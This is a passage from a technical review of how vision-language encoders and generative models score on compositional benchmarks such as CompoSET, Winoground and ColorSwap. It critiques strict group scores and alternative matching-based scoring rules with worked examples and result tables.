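All 22 encoders score between 17% and 52% when a colour is changed, but all except one score at most 5.8% when two colours are swapped. This is one of the clearest comparisons between detecting an attribute and binding it to an object, because both kinds of edit use the same scenes. The exception, DreamLIP, was trained on long, detailed captions written by another model. Long test captions also lowered its score less. The best SigLIP 2 model fell from 14.6% with short captions to 12.4% with long ones, while DreamLIP stayed at about 13% to 14%.

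Delisle and Perona are less convincing when they argue that training on false captions does not carry over to edited images, because they compare NegCLIP's 7.0% with the 7.8% of a CLIP model trained on other data. NegCLIP started as an ordinary CLIP B/32, which scores 4.4%. Compared with that model, NegCLIP improved from 20% to 31% on changed colours and from 2.2% to 3.2% on swapped ones, so the training seems to have helped much more with noticing colours than with binding them to objects.

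### A model that always prefers one caption

Delisle and Perona take the very low scores on swapped colours to mean that encoders "systematically prefer the wrong assignment rather than guess". There is a simpler way to score below chance. Suppose a model always favours "on" over "under", and its scores do not depend on the photograph at all:

| | "The mug is on the table" | "The mug is under the table" |
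|---|---|---|
| Mug on the table | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Mug under the table | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The model picks the right caption for the first photograph and the wrong one for the second. Half its caption choices are right, but it fails this item and would fail every other item in the same way. Its group score is therefore zero, even though the right and wrong matchings have the same total, 0.58.

A model can fail even when its scores contain some correct information. If the bottom row were 0.30 and 0.28, each caption would score higher with its own photograph, and the correct pairings would have the higher total, 0.59 against 0.57. But both photographs would still score higher with the "on" caption, so the model would get no credit.

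CLIP does something close to this on the photographs that Kamath, Hessel and Chang staged for their test, What's Up. When Delisle and Perona offered CLIP B/32 two opposite captions, it chose correctly for 92.2% of the "on" photographs but only 22.3% of the "under" ones. It therefore also chose "on" for 77.7% of the photographs that showed an object under something. Their figures for single photographs and for pairs are enough to work out how often CLIP got both photographs wrong:

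| Pair of captions | Both photographs right | Both wrong | Same caption for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On / under | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| Left of / right of | 5% | 3% | 92% |
| In front of / behind | 4% | 13% | 83% |

A model that preferred the wrong arrangement would often get both photographs wrong. CLIP never did this with "on" and "under", and rarely with "left" and "right". With "in front of" and "behind", it got both wrong more often than it got both right, but there are only about a hundred such pairs. In most cases, it gave both photographs the same caption. Its group score on these pairs was 1.2%. Delisle and Perona explain this result as a fixed preference for certain prepositions, and the same explanation could apply to their swapped colours.

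A model that ignores word order would score zero on swaps, although they write that it would score at chance. It would give the two captions about the tin and the bottle the same score, and the group score does not count ties. A real encoder would score the captions slightly differently, but if it does not bind colours, the same caption will usually score higher for both images. This is especially likely on CompoSET, whose paired images are nearly identical.

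The scores on swapped colours are therefore good evidence that most of these encoders cannot use the binding to pick the right caption and image, but poor evidence that they prefer the wrong binding. Delisle and Perona do not report how often both *incorrect* pairings take the top two places. A rate much higher than 5.8% of the items would support their claim that the encoders prefer the wrong binding.

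### Does the strict score hide ability?

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, had already argued that the group score makes models look worse than they are. They propose asking only whether the correct matching has the higher total:

a + d > b + c

Chance on this test is 1 in 2. A fixed preference for one caption or one image no longer affects the result, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

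| Test | Model | Strict group score | Correct matching has the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | CLIP B/16 | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| Winoground | SigLIP B/16 | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| Winoground | GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| ColorSwap | CLIP B/16 | 12.0% | 77.7% |
| ColorSwap | SigLIP B/16 | 30.3% | 88.0% |
| ColorSwap | GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 97.4% |

ColorSwap, from 2024, uses pairs of images and captions in which two colours change places. CLIP's strict score is below the chance level of 1 in 6, but it rates the correct matching above the swapped one more than three times as often as the reverse. A model can therefore score below chance without favouring the wrong matching. This result may not hold for CompoSET, because the two images in a ColorSwap item differ in much more than their colours.

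Much of the jump comes from the easier test, so Zhu and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as hidden ability. SigLIP's 67% on Winoground is about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which is a real but modest ability. Zhu and colleagues also call GPT-4.1's 91.4% the first result above human performance, but the human figure of 85.5% is a strict group score. Anyone who passes an item under the strict rule also passes it under the matching rule, so people would score at least 85.5% on the easier test and possibly much more.

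In their second step, the model treats the matchings it is most confident about as correct, trains on them, and repeats the process with less confident ones. This training uses the test items but not their correct answers. SigLIP B/16's score rose from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground and from 88% to 94% on ColorSwap.

Both steps rely on knowing which two images and captions belong together. Zhu and colleagues removed this information by matching all of a test's images to all of its captions at once. SigLIP then matched 88% of ColorSwap images and 44% of Winoground images to their own captions. A model that always found the right pair of captions but chose between them at random would score about 50%, so the Winoground result by itself is not evidence of composition.

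Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, partly answer Zhu and colleagues by separating two reasons for failing the strict test. An image may score higher with the wrong caption, or one image may score higher than the other with both captions. To remove the second problem, they average the two caption vectors and subtract from each image vector the part that points in the direction of that average. The remaining vector can still distinguish the captions, but neither image gains from matching the content the captions share. They prove that this never changes which caption scores higher for an image, and that the group score then equals the share of items on which both images score higher with their own caption.

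For CLIP B/32 on Winoground, the group score rose from 9% to 31%. In the other 69% of items, the model still scored the wrong caption higher for at least one image. Guessing would get both captions right 25% of the time, so 31% is again only a little better than chance. The correction also requires the actual pair of captions. When Anudeep and Poddar used the average of an unrelated pair, the group score fell to 7%, and the best fixed correction they tried reached only 9.75%.

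Their proof also limits how much this kind of correction could raise scores on CompoSET. The best SigLIP 2 model chose the right caption for both images on 24.5% of the items, and the right image for both captions on 29.6%. Its group score would become one of these two figures, depending on whether the images or the captions were corrected. Guessing would score 25% in either case, so removing these offsets would not reveal much ability that the group score misses.

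The matching rule is better for finding out whether the vectors contain any information about a difference. But photo search and caption agreement each involve a single caption, with no second one to compare it with. For those purposes, a strong preference for "on" is a fault, and a score that cancels it out overstates how well the model does.

### Generative models

The newest results suggest that generative models make far fewer of these mistakes. On SCoDA, in September 2026, four such models recognised 86% to 90% of the single facts, compared with 70% for CLIP, and their integration gaps were all below 2%. People scored about 94%. *VDiff-Bench* (2026), from the same month, gives a model two images and asks it to choose the description of a real difference between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered that nothing had changed on 12.1% of the questions, GPT-5.4 on 5.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro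 on 1.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 0.5%. These results show that the newer models rarely overlook a difference altogether, but the benchmark does not test binding, and a model that notices a change can still describe it wrongly.

Delisle and Perona tested three somewhat older models on 200 CompoSET items. Each model chose between two captions for an image, or between two images for a caption, instead of computing match scores.

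| Model | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

Sonnet's score is about three times the best dual encoder's, though with 200 items it is uncertain by about seven points either way. Sonnet also wrote the captions and proposed the edits, which may have given it a small advantage. The similarity between the two smaller models' scores and the dual encoders' is misleading, because the smaller models made four separate choices, and four independent guesses would all be right only 1 time in 16.

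All three models did worse at choosing images than at choosing captions, partly because of the order of the options. Gemini chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second. A bias toward the first image lowers accuracy in the same way as a bias toward "on". Delisle and Perona asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, which weights the two positions equally but does not remove the bias.

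The scoring method can matter as much as the model. For Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, Delisle and Perona measured the probability the model assigned to each caption given the image. Using these probabilities, it chose the right caption for both images on 36.5% of the items, but the right image for both captions on only 0.5%. They attribute the 0.5% result to differences between the images that affect the probabilities but are unrelated to how well a caption fits.

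CompoSET does not break down the three models' results by type of edit, so it is unclear how many of Sonnet's failures involve binding. Swapped colours may not be the main problem, since GPT-4.1 passed 91% of ColorSwap under the strict rule and InternVL3 rejected about 90% of the swapped colours in *Auto-Comp*'s two-object scenes. CompoSET's scenes are much more crowded, with about 21 detectable objects on average. Removing the surrounding objects a few at a time, while keeping the edit the same, could show whether crowding is the cause.
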